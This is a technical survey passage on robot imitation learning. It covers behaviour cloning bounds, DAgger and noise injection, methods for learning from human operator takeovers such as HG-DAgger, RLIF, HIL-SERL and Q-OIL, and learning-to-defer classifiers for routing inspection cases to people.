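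The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. Regret is at most $R\rho$, because the clone loses nothing in an episode where they never disagree. Until they first disagree, both go through the same states, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is in control. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate $\rho$, and training with log loss keeps it below a multiple of $L/n$ at any horizon. A fixed error rate of 1% per step doesn't contradict this, because it describes a clone that has stopped improving, whereas here the error rate keeps falling as demonstrations accumulate.

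Interaction can't improve on this rate in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and $\mu = 1$ in which every method, interactive or not, has regret of at least a constant times $H/n$.

The bounds describe how regret grows, but they are too loose to use for choosing a number of demonstrations. With a million candidate policies, $R = 200$ and 95% confidence, the exact version of the cloning bound, $8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, is about 280 for 100 demonstrations, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 200.

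Foster and colleagues tested horizons from 50 to 500 steps. As the horizon grew, the clone's regret, relative to a fixed total reward, hardly changed on a simulated walking robot and fell slightly on the Atari game Beamrider. Regret rose when a language model had to close longer sequences of brackets, apparently because longer sequences need a more complex policy. The experts were computer policies with the same network architecture as the clones, so the clones could represent the experts' policies, which a factory cannot assume when the experts are its human operators.

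People also vary their actions. For an expert who acts partly at random, the main term of the bound becomes $\sqrt{\sigma^2 L/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. Halving the regret then takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In the worst case, the number needed grows with $H^2$ again, and interaction can't prevent that either.

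### What interaction still buys

Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice and construct several cases where it does. In one, the expert's first action follows a very complicated rule, but the second action can repair any mistake in the first. Ordinary cloning has to learn the complicated rule, while DAgger only has to learn the repair. In another, a state that the expert never visits reveals the expert's policy, and a learner that deliberately goes there can identify that policy almost at once. Interaction may also help when no available policy matches the expert exactly. An irreducible error rate can then give ordinary cloning an additional loss that grows with both $R$ and $H$, though they leave open how much of this loss interaction would remove.

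A more practical case rests on how one counts the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count labelled episodes, whereas Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states. Their algorithm runs the current policy, picks one state from the run at random, asks for one label and updates. After $N$ labels its regret is at most about $\mu H L/N$. If one label costs as much as $C$ recorded steps, the same budget pays for $CN/H$ demonstrations, and cloning's bound becomes $RHL/(CN)$. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when

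$$C \ll \frac{R}{\mu}.$$

With $R = 200$ and $\mu = 10$, the right side is 20, so a label that costs as much as five recorded steps is worth buying. If a slip can lose the gear permanently, the right side falls to about 1, and labels are probably not worth buying because one is unlikely to cost less than a recorded step. On several of four simulated walking and running tasks, the algorithm matched or beat cloning with half as many labelled states. The gain was smaller on the easier tasks. Li and Zhang also give a version that starts from existing demonstrations, with a guarantee not much worse than for either source alone.

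Their expert was again a trained network, which can immediately give the right action for any state. A human expert has to name the right action for an arm they are not steering. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016) suggests that people find this hard and often mislabel states. It also suggests that ordinary demonstrations may work as well as this kind of labeling when the model is expressive and data is plentiful. Many later systems avoid this problem by letting the operator take over the controls, or by having software request the takeover.

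Even with better labels, the expert's skill would limit DAgger, because regret measures how far the policy falls short of the expert. If the operator knocks every gear against the shaft, the labels DAgger collects in hundreds of new states will repeat that habit. A clumsy expert can also increase $\mu$, because they take longer to undo a mistake.

### Smooth movements are harder

Foster and colleagues' argument suits choices from a list, such as button presses or words. A robot arm's movements are continuous, and a clone that moves 5.01 mm where the expert moved 5 mm counts as disagreeing, so $\rho$ is practically 1. How far the clone drifts depends instead on whether small deviations grow or shrink. A 1 mm error that grows by 5% per step reaches 13 cm after 100 steps. If errors shrink by 5% per step, the total never exceeds 20 mm, even with a new 1 mm error at every step.

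Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that cloning can be unsafe even when disturbances to the system die away. They construct two such systems, each with an expert who keeps it stable. Each expert's policy would destabilise the other system, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it faces. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates well will therefore destabilise one of them, and its error can grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from ordinary expert recordings can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

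One way round the first result is action chunking, in which the policy predicts a short sequence of movements and carries it out before taking another observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that long enough chunks prevent exponential growth in error when the system is stable without feedback from the policy. Robot arms are often stable in this way because a low-level controller pulls them towards each commanded position. On a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking made the results far worse.

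### Disturbing the demonstrations

Unstable systems need a different kind of recording, which noise injection provides without ever putting the learner in control. While the operator demonstrates, the computer adds small random disturbances to the commands, and the operator corrects for them. The recordings therefore show how to return from slightly wrong positions.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, set the disturbance to resemble the robot's own errors. They train a policy on the first demonstrations and measure how far its actions $\hat\pi(s)$ are from the supervisor's:

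$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1H\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^\star(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^\star(s_t)\big)^{\!\top}.$$

This matrix gives the size and direction of the typical error. The method scales the matrix up or down according to a guess about the final policy's error. If the policy is typically off by 2 mm in one direction, tripling the variance gives disturbances with a standard deviation of about 3.5 mm.

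Four people with robotics experience tested this by teaching a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, the first 10 without added noise. Success averaged 49% with plain cloning, 79% with noise at three times the measured variance, and 72% at six times. Laskey and colleagues suspect that the strongest noise was too much for the supervisors, but with four people, the difference between 79% and 72% could easily be chance. Adding noise also reduced performance during data collection less than DAgger did. On a simulated humanoid, noise cut the supervisor's reward by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the supervisor.

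Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues later proved that a single round of noise can be enough, without observing the learner. If half the demonstrations are disturbed and half are not, the clone's error grows at most linearly with the horizon, provided the movements are smooth and the expert can steady the system. The training data must contain the command the expert intended, not the disturbed command the robot carried out. In their simulations, learning from the disturbed commands was catastrophic at high noise, while learning from the intended ones matched DAgger and DART.

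They used equal noise in all directions, which had worked badly for Laskey and colleagues, probably because the noise in that earlier work was too large. It had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, whereas even the strong setting in the later tests moved each joint command by only about 0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Wang and Kantor (2026), in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, add disturbances to the recorded data, so the operator never has to deal with them. They start with ordinary recordings of an expert taking over from the policy. They find the direction of the policy's errors by comparing its predictions with what the expert did next. To find the size of the errors, they run different blends of policy and expert in a simulator and extrapolate to the policy alone. They then shift the recorded states by random amounts of that size and compute a short, smooth path from each shifted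 state back to the expert's trajectory. The policy trains on these paths and the original recordings.

In a simulation of a three-link arm that moves in a plane, cloning succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. Five rounds of takeovers raised this to 87.3%, and adding the calibrated noise raised it to 89.3%. Averaged over the rounds, the noise added a small but statistically reliable 2.8 percentage points. The calibrated noise performed as well as the best fixed noise level, which one would otherwise have to find by trial and error. The best fixed level also fell from 8–16 times the arm's typical step in the first round to 2–4 times by the fourth, because a better policy makes smaller errors.

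In a more realistic simulation of reaching an engine lever, success was about 57% after one round of takeovers, and adding the noise raised it to 69%. The standard errors were 4 to 6 points, so this gain is less certain. The shifted states in this second test also kept their original camera images, which no longer quite matched the arm's position. A planning program acted as the expert in both tests, so the method remains untested with human takeovers.

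### A decision rule

1. Train one policy on half the demonstrations and one on all of them, and run both where a mistake can do no harm. If the second does clearly better, keep recording.
2. If it doesn't, find the moment where each failed attempt went wrong. Errors in familiar states point to faulty demonstrations or a poor model, which neither labels nor noise will cure if the expert is the source. Errors that follow a drift into unfamiliar states call for recovery data.
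3. Estimate $\mu$. Put the arm in some of those unfamiliar states, let a good operator finish the job, and count the extra steps. The worst case matters more than the average.
4. If a mistake by the arm could injure someone or break something expensive, don't let it run freely to collect labels. Disturb the operator's demonstrations instead, by amounts the operator can always correct, or generate the recoveries in simulation.
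5. If mistakes are safe and cheap to undo, time how long an operator takes to label a state and to record a step. When the ratio is well below $R/\mu$, spend the operator's hours on the states the arm reaches. Otherwise, spend them on more demonstrations, half of them disturbed.
6. If mistakes are safe but final, as when the gear rolls under the bench, there is no recovery to teach. Record more of the moments just before the loss, and keep a person ready to take over at those points.

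## Learning from human takeovers

When an operator takes over from a robot arm, the timing shows that they found the arm's recent behaviour unacceptable, and the correction shows what they did instead. These two signals may not be equally reliable. For example, an operator may notice immediately that a gear is slipping but respond clumsily. Methods for learning from takeovers differ mainly in how much they rely on each signal.

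### Copying the correction

Because people find DAgger's labelling hard, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, give the person full control instead. They argue that people steer by watching how the machine responds, so their actions get worse when control switches at random or when their commands have no effect. The operator takes over when the robot leaves the states they consider safe, steers it back and returns control. If $g(s) = 1$ while the person is in control, each round adds the data

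$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}} = \{(s, \pi_H(s)) : g(s) = 1\},$$

and the next policy comes from ordinary behaviour cloning on these corrections and all the earlier data. The method assumes that people with uninterrupted control act well. It doesn't train on the robot's own steps at all.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained by behavioral cloning left the road six times and hit one obstacle. DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The test used only five obstacle layouts, so the difference between DAgger and HG-DAgger could be due to chance, though HG-DAgger also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

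*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which a policy that copies only the corrections imitates the recoveries perfectly but still does arbitrarily badly at avoiding the need for them. For example, a robot arm could become good at catching slipping gears but continue to grip them badly.

### Constraints from takeovers and from silence

Expert Intervention Learning, or EIL, also uses the time when the operator does nothing. It gives each action in each state a cost $Q(s,a)$, and the policy picks the action with the lowest cost. Unlike the earlier $Q$, this cost doesn't predict a total reward. It only has to satisfy three constraints, where $B$ is a fixed threshold:

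- $Q(s,a) \le B$ for robot actions that the operator let pass.
- $Q(s,a) > B$ for robot actions shortly before a takeover.
- $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for each correction $a$ and every alternative $a'$.

Training minimises the total violation:

$$\sum_{\text{let pass}} \max(0, Q - B) + \sum_{\text{before takeover}} \max(0, B - Q) + \lambda \sum_{\text{corrections}} \sum_{a'} \max\big(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big).$$

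With $B = 0$, a grip that the operator tolerated adds 0.4 to the loss if its cost is 0.4, and adds nothing if its cost is 0 or less. The arm can therefore keep a grip that differs from the operator's, as long as the operator accepts it. The method assumes that people take over as soon as behaviour leaves an acceptable region, and only then.

Learning from takeovers requires choosing how many steps before each takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose 15 because their car planned 15 steps ahead, which was usually longer than the driver's reaction time. The first moments of a correction can also count as bad, because the operator starts in a state that the robot should have avoided.

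On a real model car taking a sharp corner, HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human control to stop colliding, while EIL needed 311. But after 24 rounds of training, HG-DAgger's steering was about 60% jerkier than EIL's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's data, which consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. In simulation, by contrast, EIL needed less human control than HG-DAgger. The driver in the real test was told to intervene as consistently as possible, which favors a method that depends on consistency. When a simulated expert judged similar states differently, both methods stopped improving early.

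### Weighting the data around a takeover

Sirius, the system that Liu and colleagues ran as a loop of deployment and retraining, keeps to behaviour cloning but changes how much each step counts. It sorts the data into demonstrations, corrections, robot steps just before a takeover, and all other robot steps. If class $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the data and should make up a share $P^*(c)$, each step in it gets the weight

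$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}.$$

Corrections get half the total weight, the steps before a takeover get none, demonstrations keep their original share, and other robot steps get the rest. Suppose the data are 20% demonstrations, 10% corrections, 5% steps before takeovers and 65% other robot steps. Each demonstration step then has a weight of 1, each correction step 5, each step before a takeover 0, and each other robot step 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46.

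Liu and colleagues discard the last 15 robot steps (about two seconds) before each takeover because their operator took that long to react on average. If another operator takes four seconds to react, two seconds of bad behaviour stay in the data and the next policy copies them. In simulation, success fell when they removed the special weight for demonstrations, corrections or the steps before takeovers. It also fell when corrections had much more or much less than half the total weight.

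The corrected episodes were also the most useful to store. On a nut-assembly task with more than 3,000 recorded trajectories, Liu and colleagues kept only 500, discarding those with the fewest corrections first. A policy trained on these 500 did at least as well as one trained on the full set.

### Treating a takeover as a penalty

If operators can spot trouble better than they can fix it, an agent should learn from when they step in. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies this learns to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation. Their method uses reinforcement learning with the reward

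$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at the next step,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The value function carries the penalty back to earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, a grip that always leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.60, and one that does so half the time has a value of about −0.30, so the agent prefers the second. Corrections stay in the data as experience, but the agent is not trained to imitate them.

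RLIF's assumption is about judgement. In the simulated tests, the person steps in with 95% probability when their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a margin $\delta$, according to a reference value function. If $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the policy behind that value function and $\pi^{\text{exp}}$ is how the person acts, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most

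$$\min\big\{V^{\star} - V^{\text{ref}},\; V^{\star} - V^{\text{exp}}\big\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with these two. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only $V^\star - V^{\text{exp}}$. If the operator's judgement matches a policy 5 points short of the best, but their own handling is 30 points short, the first term is 5 for RLIF and 30 for DAgger.

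The table shows scores with the weakest simulated experts, on a scale where 100 is a good reference policy.

| Task | Expert's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, randomly timed takeovers | RLIF, well-timed takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate a pen | About 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walk | About 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hop | About 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

Good timing clearly helps, but randomly timed takeovers also scored high on the hopping task, which suggests that timing is not the whole explanation. With a person supervising a real robot arm, RLIF inserted a peg in every attempt after six rounds (about 20 minutes) and unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts after seven.

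RLIF doesn't reward finishing the task. An arm that hovers above the gear forever would therefore avoid every penalty, unless the operator also takes over when the arm makes no progress.

### Mixing corrections into reinforcement learning

HIL-SERL, from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, lets the outcome decide whether a correction was good. A classifier looks at the camera images and gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete. The system stores 20–30 demonstrations in one buffer and the robot's own steps in another, and puts every correction in both. Each training batch takes half its data from each buffer, so human actions make up at least half the batch. The updates minimise

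$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\bar Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_\pi = -\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) + \alpha \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

$\bar Q$ is a slowly changing copy of $Q$, and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ keeps the policy trying different actions. If an operator's correction leads to a slow success, the agent can find and switch to a faster one. People have to bring the robot into useful states, but they don't have to act optimally there.

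Luo and colleagues found that operators' corrections worked best when they were brief and specific, with the robot free to explore in between. They warn against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these inflate the value function and can destabilise training. For instance, if the operator finishes the task every time a gear slips, the robot can learn to treat slipping as a step towards success.

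The trained policies succeeded in every test, on tasks that included inserting computer memory, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took 6. Behaviour cloning averaged about 50% success, and its successful attempts took 1.8 times as long. Training for one striking result, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, used demonstrations but no takeovers. Researchers still often compare methods with HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) tests a newer method against both on five real tasks.

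| Method | Robot's steps before a takeover | Correction | Assumption about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Ignored | Copied | Acts well when in full control |
| EIL | Cost pushed above the threshold | Copied | Steps in exactly when behaviour stops being acceptable |
| Sirius | Given no weight | Copied, with half the total weight | Acts well and reacts within about two seconds |
| RLIF | Last step penalised | Used as experience | Knows when to step in |
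| HIL-SERL | Judged by the task's outcome | Judged by outcome, sampled more often | Leads the robot to useful states |

### When people step in, and how well they correct

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) checked such assumptions against real behaviour. Eight people familiar with teleoperation each supervised a simulated arm on three robomimic tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions (single steps), including about 40,000 corrections. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its value function $V^*$ to judge both the robot and the people.

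The quality of the robot's latest action barely distinguished the moments when people took over from other moments. Progress over several steps, $V^*(s_t) - V^*(s_{t-k})$, distinguished them better, because takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a fall in value. This finding is consistent with RLIF's hovering arm but raises doubts about its simulated tests, in which the expert reacted to single actions.

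Progress is still a weak predictor of takeovers. On held-out data, a rule based on progress caught 61% of the steps with a takeover, but only 17.5% of the steps it flagged had one. A rule based on single actions caught 45%, and 11% of the steps it flagged had a takeover. The fitted progress rule predicts a takeover only after the value has fallen noticeably over nine steps, so it describes people reacting to setbacks more than to slow progress.

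People's corrections were worse than their demonstrations. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by how long the task should take after it, relative to the best action in the same state. Corrections averaged 3.16 and demonstrations 1.91, so if the best action leaves 20 steps to go, an average correction leaves about 63 and an average demonstrated action about 38. When each correction was assessed as a whole segment, 30% moved the arm further from success. Part of the difference may arise because people have to correct the arm in awkward positions that they seldom reach in their own demonstrations. Even so, the person's action was better than the robot's in 52–70% of cases, depending on the participant, so the corrections contained some useful guidance.

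People also tended to show a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as gripping an object from the other side. Copying every correction can then pull the policy between two solutions, either of which would work alone.

### A bonus that doesn't reward the mistake

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, gives each corrective action a small bonus $b$, so that the robot tries similar actions without having to copy them exactly. A simple bonus would also reward the mistakes that lead to corrections. Suppose a firm grip is worth 0.55, while a loose grip makes the gear slip and brings a takeover, after which the task is worth 0.50. A bonus of 0.10 raises the correction's value to 0.60. Reinforcement learning passes this value back to the previous step, so the loose grip also becomes worth 0.60, more than the firm grip, and the arm learns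 to let gears slip. A ten-step correction would add the bonus ten times.

Q-OIL therefore trains two value estimates, or critics, towards these targets:

$$\begin{aligned} Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'), \\ Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) &\leftarrow r + b\,\mathbf{1}[\text{person in control}] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a'). \end{aligned}$$

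The policy maximises $Q_{\text{opt}}$, with a small term for copying corrections. Both targets use $Q_{\text{task}}$, which never includes the bonus, for the value of the next state. In the example, the correction is still worth 0.60 once the gear is slipping, but the loose grip that caused the slip stays at 0.50.

In a grid-world test, a single critic spread the bonus over every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics it reached the goal. On the robomimic tasks, Q-OIL with two critics worked about equally well for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while a single critic did worse as the bonus grew.

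Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest takeovers. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps, so the comparison measures how quickly the methods learn, not how well they perform after hours of training. On three tasks with a real arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than the other methods', and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

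Teegavarapu and colleagues also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained vision-language-action model on two-armed tasks. The model trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while reinforcement learning with copied corrections never succeeded. On pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts and the alternative in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. When simulated corrections were perfect, copying them did about as well as Q-OIL, so Q-OIL's added complexity helps mainly when corrections are poor.

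### Following people only where they agree

An operator's corrections can be more reliable in one direction than in another. For example, an operator may always lower a slipping gear to the same height but shift it sideways by varying amounts. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to decide how closely the robot should follow the corrections in each direction.

A frozen vision-language-action model proposes a short sequence of movements $\tilde a$, and a small trained policy adjusts it to $a$. A separate correction model predicts how a person would change the proposal. For each dimension $j$ it gives the expected corrected action $\hat a_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. Training then solves

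$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[-Q(s,a) + \eta\,\|a - \tilde a\|^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac1D \sum_{j=1}^{D} \frac{(a_j - \hat a_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} \le \varepsilon.$$

$D$ is the number of dimensions, $\eta$ sets how strongly the policy stays near the proposal, and $\varepsilon$ sets how tight the constraint is. If people's corrections vary by 1 mm in height and 5 mm sideways, an adjustment 2 mm from the expected correction adds 4 to the sum if the difference is in height, but only 0.16 if it is sideways. So the arm stays close to the person's height but can look for a better sideways position.

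The table gives success rates over 60 attempts per task. DSRL steers the frozen model without using corrections, and RLT stores corrections but treats all dimensions alike.

| Method | Phone charging | Snack hanging | Cloth aligning | Bowl placing (simulated) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before online training | 90.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 38.8% |
| DSRL | 93.3% | 13.3% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 42.1% |
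| RLT | 58.3% | 21.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% |
| BEE | 100.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |

The averages apply to a small budget of 90 episodes per real task and 45 in simulation. With about three times the data, RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging, so much of BEE's lead on that task comes from learning faster. The scores for phone charging and cloth aligning cover only the final precise phase. Zhao and colleagues had to write their own version of RLT because no public version existed. DSRL has no way to use corrections, so the 42.1% is weak evidence of how best to learn from them.

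Replacing the separate constraints with a single one for all dimensions is a better test of the central idea. This made no difference to success on phone charging, but success on snack hanging fell far below BEE's. The direct evidence for treating dimensions separately therefore comes mainly from snack hanging. BEE would also hold the robot to any bad habit its operators share, because their corrections would then vary little. Zhao and colleagues leave tests with several operators for later work.

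### Learning how each person errs

*MIND MELD*, by Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, tries to correct people's actions before the robot learns from them. The actions are DAgger-style labels. While a simulated car drives itself, a person turns a steering wheel to show what the car should do. Some people turn too far, and others respond late.

Everyone first labels the same recorded drives, for which a planner has computed the right answers. A network then learns to predict the gap between the right label $o_t$ and the person's label $a_t$:

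$$\hat d_t = f(z_t, w_p) \approx o_t - a_t, \qquad \text{corrected label} = a_t + \hat d_t.$$

Here $z_t$ summarises the person's labels shortly before and after step $t$, and $w_p$ is a short list of numbers describing person $p$'s style. For a new person, the network stays fixed and only $w_p$ is learned. If someone turns the wheel 120° where 100° is right, the network should learn to subtract 20°.

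Schrum and colleagues trained the network on 76 people and tested it on 42 others, whose calibration labels it improved by 37.6%. On a different driving task, cars trained on the corrected labels reached the goal 2.1 times as often as cars trained with plain DAgger. This is stronger evidence about how people differ than most robot studies offer, though the participants were mostly students and each label was a single wheel angle.

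Because the right answers come from a planner, this method could in principle also remove a habit that everybody shares. But it needs tasks with known answers, and each person has to make the same kinds of errors on those tasks as on the real one. A factory could try it with a few simulated gear placements, but nobody has shown that it works for takeovers of a robot arm.

### Logging a takeover

Since the methods need different labels, a factory should store what happened and compute the labels later.

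| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Who is in control at each step | Separates corrections from the robot's behaviour |
| The robot's proposed action as well as the executed one, including during the takeover | Shows what the person changed |
| The time of each handover, and when the trouble began | Gives that operator's reaction time |
| Operator, device and policy version | Reveals differences in skill and style |
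| The reason for the takeover | A shift change says nothing about the robot's behaviour |
| When the operator was watching | Silence means approval only if someone was looking |
| The outcome, and who finished the task | Keeps rescued attempts out of the robot's successes |

After the episode, the operator can choose the reason for the takeover from a short list. Someone has to watch the video and mark when the trouble started, but a few dozen takeovers per operator should be enough to estimate the typical delay between the start of the trouble and the takeover.

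Several mistakes are easy to make with such a log:

- **Copying the actions that led to the takeover.** Plain behaviour cloning on the full log does this, and it also happens when the excluded window is shorter than the operator's reaction time. Leave those steps out of the copying loss, but don't delete them, because penalties and value functions need them.
- **Paying the robot for being rescued.** If one value function includes both the task reward and a bonus for corrections, check whether the value of the steps before takeovers rises during training.
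- **Replacing the robot's proposal with the correction.** When Zhao and colleagues withheld the proposal from their correction model, success on snack hanging was lower than with no correction model at all.
- **Treating every correction as expert data.** Compare the state at the start and end of each correction. If the gear is no closer to the shaft, keep the takeover as evidence of a problem but don't copy the movement.
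- **Finishing the job out of habit.** Unless safety requires more, the operator should fix the immediate problem and hand back control, so that the robot's own attempt can show whether the correction helped.

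## Deciding who handles a single case

Before a person can correct a machine, something has to decide to send them the case. This decision is simplest when cases don't affect each other, as when software checks photographs of gears for cracks and defers some of them to an inspector. The inspector's answer is final for the deferred photographs, and the software's answer is final for the rest.

### Chow's rule

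Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the probability that $y$ is the right answer for input $x$. The classifier's best guess is then wrong with probability $1 - \max_y \eta_y(x)$. If a mistake costs 1 and declining costs $c$, the classifier should decline when

$$1 - \max_y \eta_y(x) > c.$$

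With $c = 0.15$, the classifier answers only if its confidence is at least 85%. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that one can build such a classifier by estimating the probabilities and putting them into the formula. The rule depends on the accuracy of those estimates. A network that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 95% will answer cases it should decline.

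The rule also assigns the same penalty to every declined case. In a factory, a person still has to judge each declined gear, and finds some harder to judge than others.

### Adding the person to the rule

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the model accounts for how well the person would do on the case. They proved that declining for a fixed penalty is the special case where the person's loss is the same on every input. In one of their examples, a model is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should keep those cases despite its low confidence.

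The optimal rule follows from comparing two expected costs. Let $Y$ be the true answer, $M$ the person's answer and $c(x)$ the cost of asking, with a mistake again costing 1. Keeping the case costs $1 - \max_y \eta_y(x)$ on average, and deferring it costs $1 - P(M = Y \mid x) + c(x)$. The software should therefore defer when

$$P(M = Y \mid x) - c(x) \;\ge\; \max_y \eta_y(x).$$

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this for the case where asking the expert carries no penalty, and notes that the same analysis can include one.

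Suppose the software is right about a gear with probability 0.80 and the inspector with probability 0.85. Count each mistake as a loss of 1. If asking the inspector adds no loss, the expected loss is 0.20 when the software keeps the case and 0.15 when it defers, so it should defer. If asking adds a loss of 0.10, the expected loss from deferring rises to 0.25, and the software should keep the case. The two options are equal when asking adds a loss of 0.05, one-twentieth of the loss from a mistake.

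Low confidence alone is a poor rule because it considers only one side of the comparison. Suppose the inspector has time for one of these two gears:

| Gear | Software right | Inspector right | Deferred for low confidence? | Deferred by the optimal rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil covers part of the surface | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes | No |
| Faint line beside a tooth | 0.90 | 0.99 | No | Yes |

Deferring the gear with the lower confidence gives $0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45$ correct answers on average. Deferring the other gear gives $0.60 + 0.99 = 1.59$ and takes the same amount of the inspector's time.

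The inspector may also notice things that the camera misses, for example by tilting the gear under a lamp. This raises $P(M = Y \mid x)$, so deferral can help even if the software makes the best possible use of the photograph. However, it is hard to tell from the photograph alone which gears the lamp would help with.

### Training the classifier and the deferral together

One approach is to train one model to classify gears and another to predict when the inspector will be right, then compare their confidence. This gives the optimal rule if the estimates are perfect, but a limited classifier trained this way uses some of its capacity on cases that the inspector will handle anyway. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A classifier that can only draw a straight boundary fits neither group well if it trains on both, but it could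 fit the smaller group well if the expert handled the larger one.

Joint training should minimise the expected number of mistakes by whoever answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[h(x) \ne y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) = 0] + \mathbf{1}[M \ne y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x) = 1]\big].$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, and $r(x)$ is 1 if the software defers. This count changes in jumps, so a small change to a network's weights usually leaves it the same and gives training no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. They add one output to the network, written $\bot$, which stands for deferral. The network turns its scores into probabilities $p$ that add up to 1 over all the labels and $\bot$, and training minimises

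$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[M = y]\,\log p_\bot.$$

The first term is the usual log loss for the correct label. The second raises the deferral output on cases where the person was right. The two terms compete on those cases because the probabilities must sum to one.

If $a = P(M = Y \mid x)$, the loss is lowest at

$$p_y = \frac{\eta_y(x)}{1 + a}, \qquad p_\bot = \frac{a}{1 + a}.$$

For the gear with probabilities 0.80 and 0.85, the outputs are 0.432 for the software's preferred label, 0.108 for the other label and 0.459 for deferral. The output for deferral is highest, so the inspector gets the gear, as the optimal rule requires.

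A more general version covers the cost of asking. It weights each output by how much cheaper that choice is than the worst choice on the same case:

$$-\sum_i \big(\max_j c(j) - c(i)\big)\log p_i.$$

The sum runs over the labels and the option to defer, and $c(i)$ is the cost of choosing $i$. When asking a person costs 0.10, the best outputs for the same gear are 0.454 for the preferred label and 0.426 for deferral, so the software labels the gear itself.

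### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it over all possible functions would give the optimal rule. Real training uses limited data and a particular network, so Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish this guarantee, called Bayes-consistency, from two others. Realizable consistency means that if some model of the chosen type, together with the experts, would make no mistakes, then minimising the surrogate produces such a model. A consistency bound limits how far the deferral error can be from its best value when the surrogate loss is still above its minimum.

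Later work showed that Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks realizable consistency. Mao and colleagues construct losses for choosing between several experts, and one of these losses has all three guarantees.

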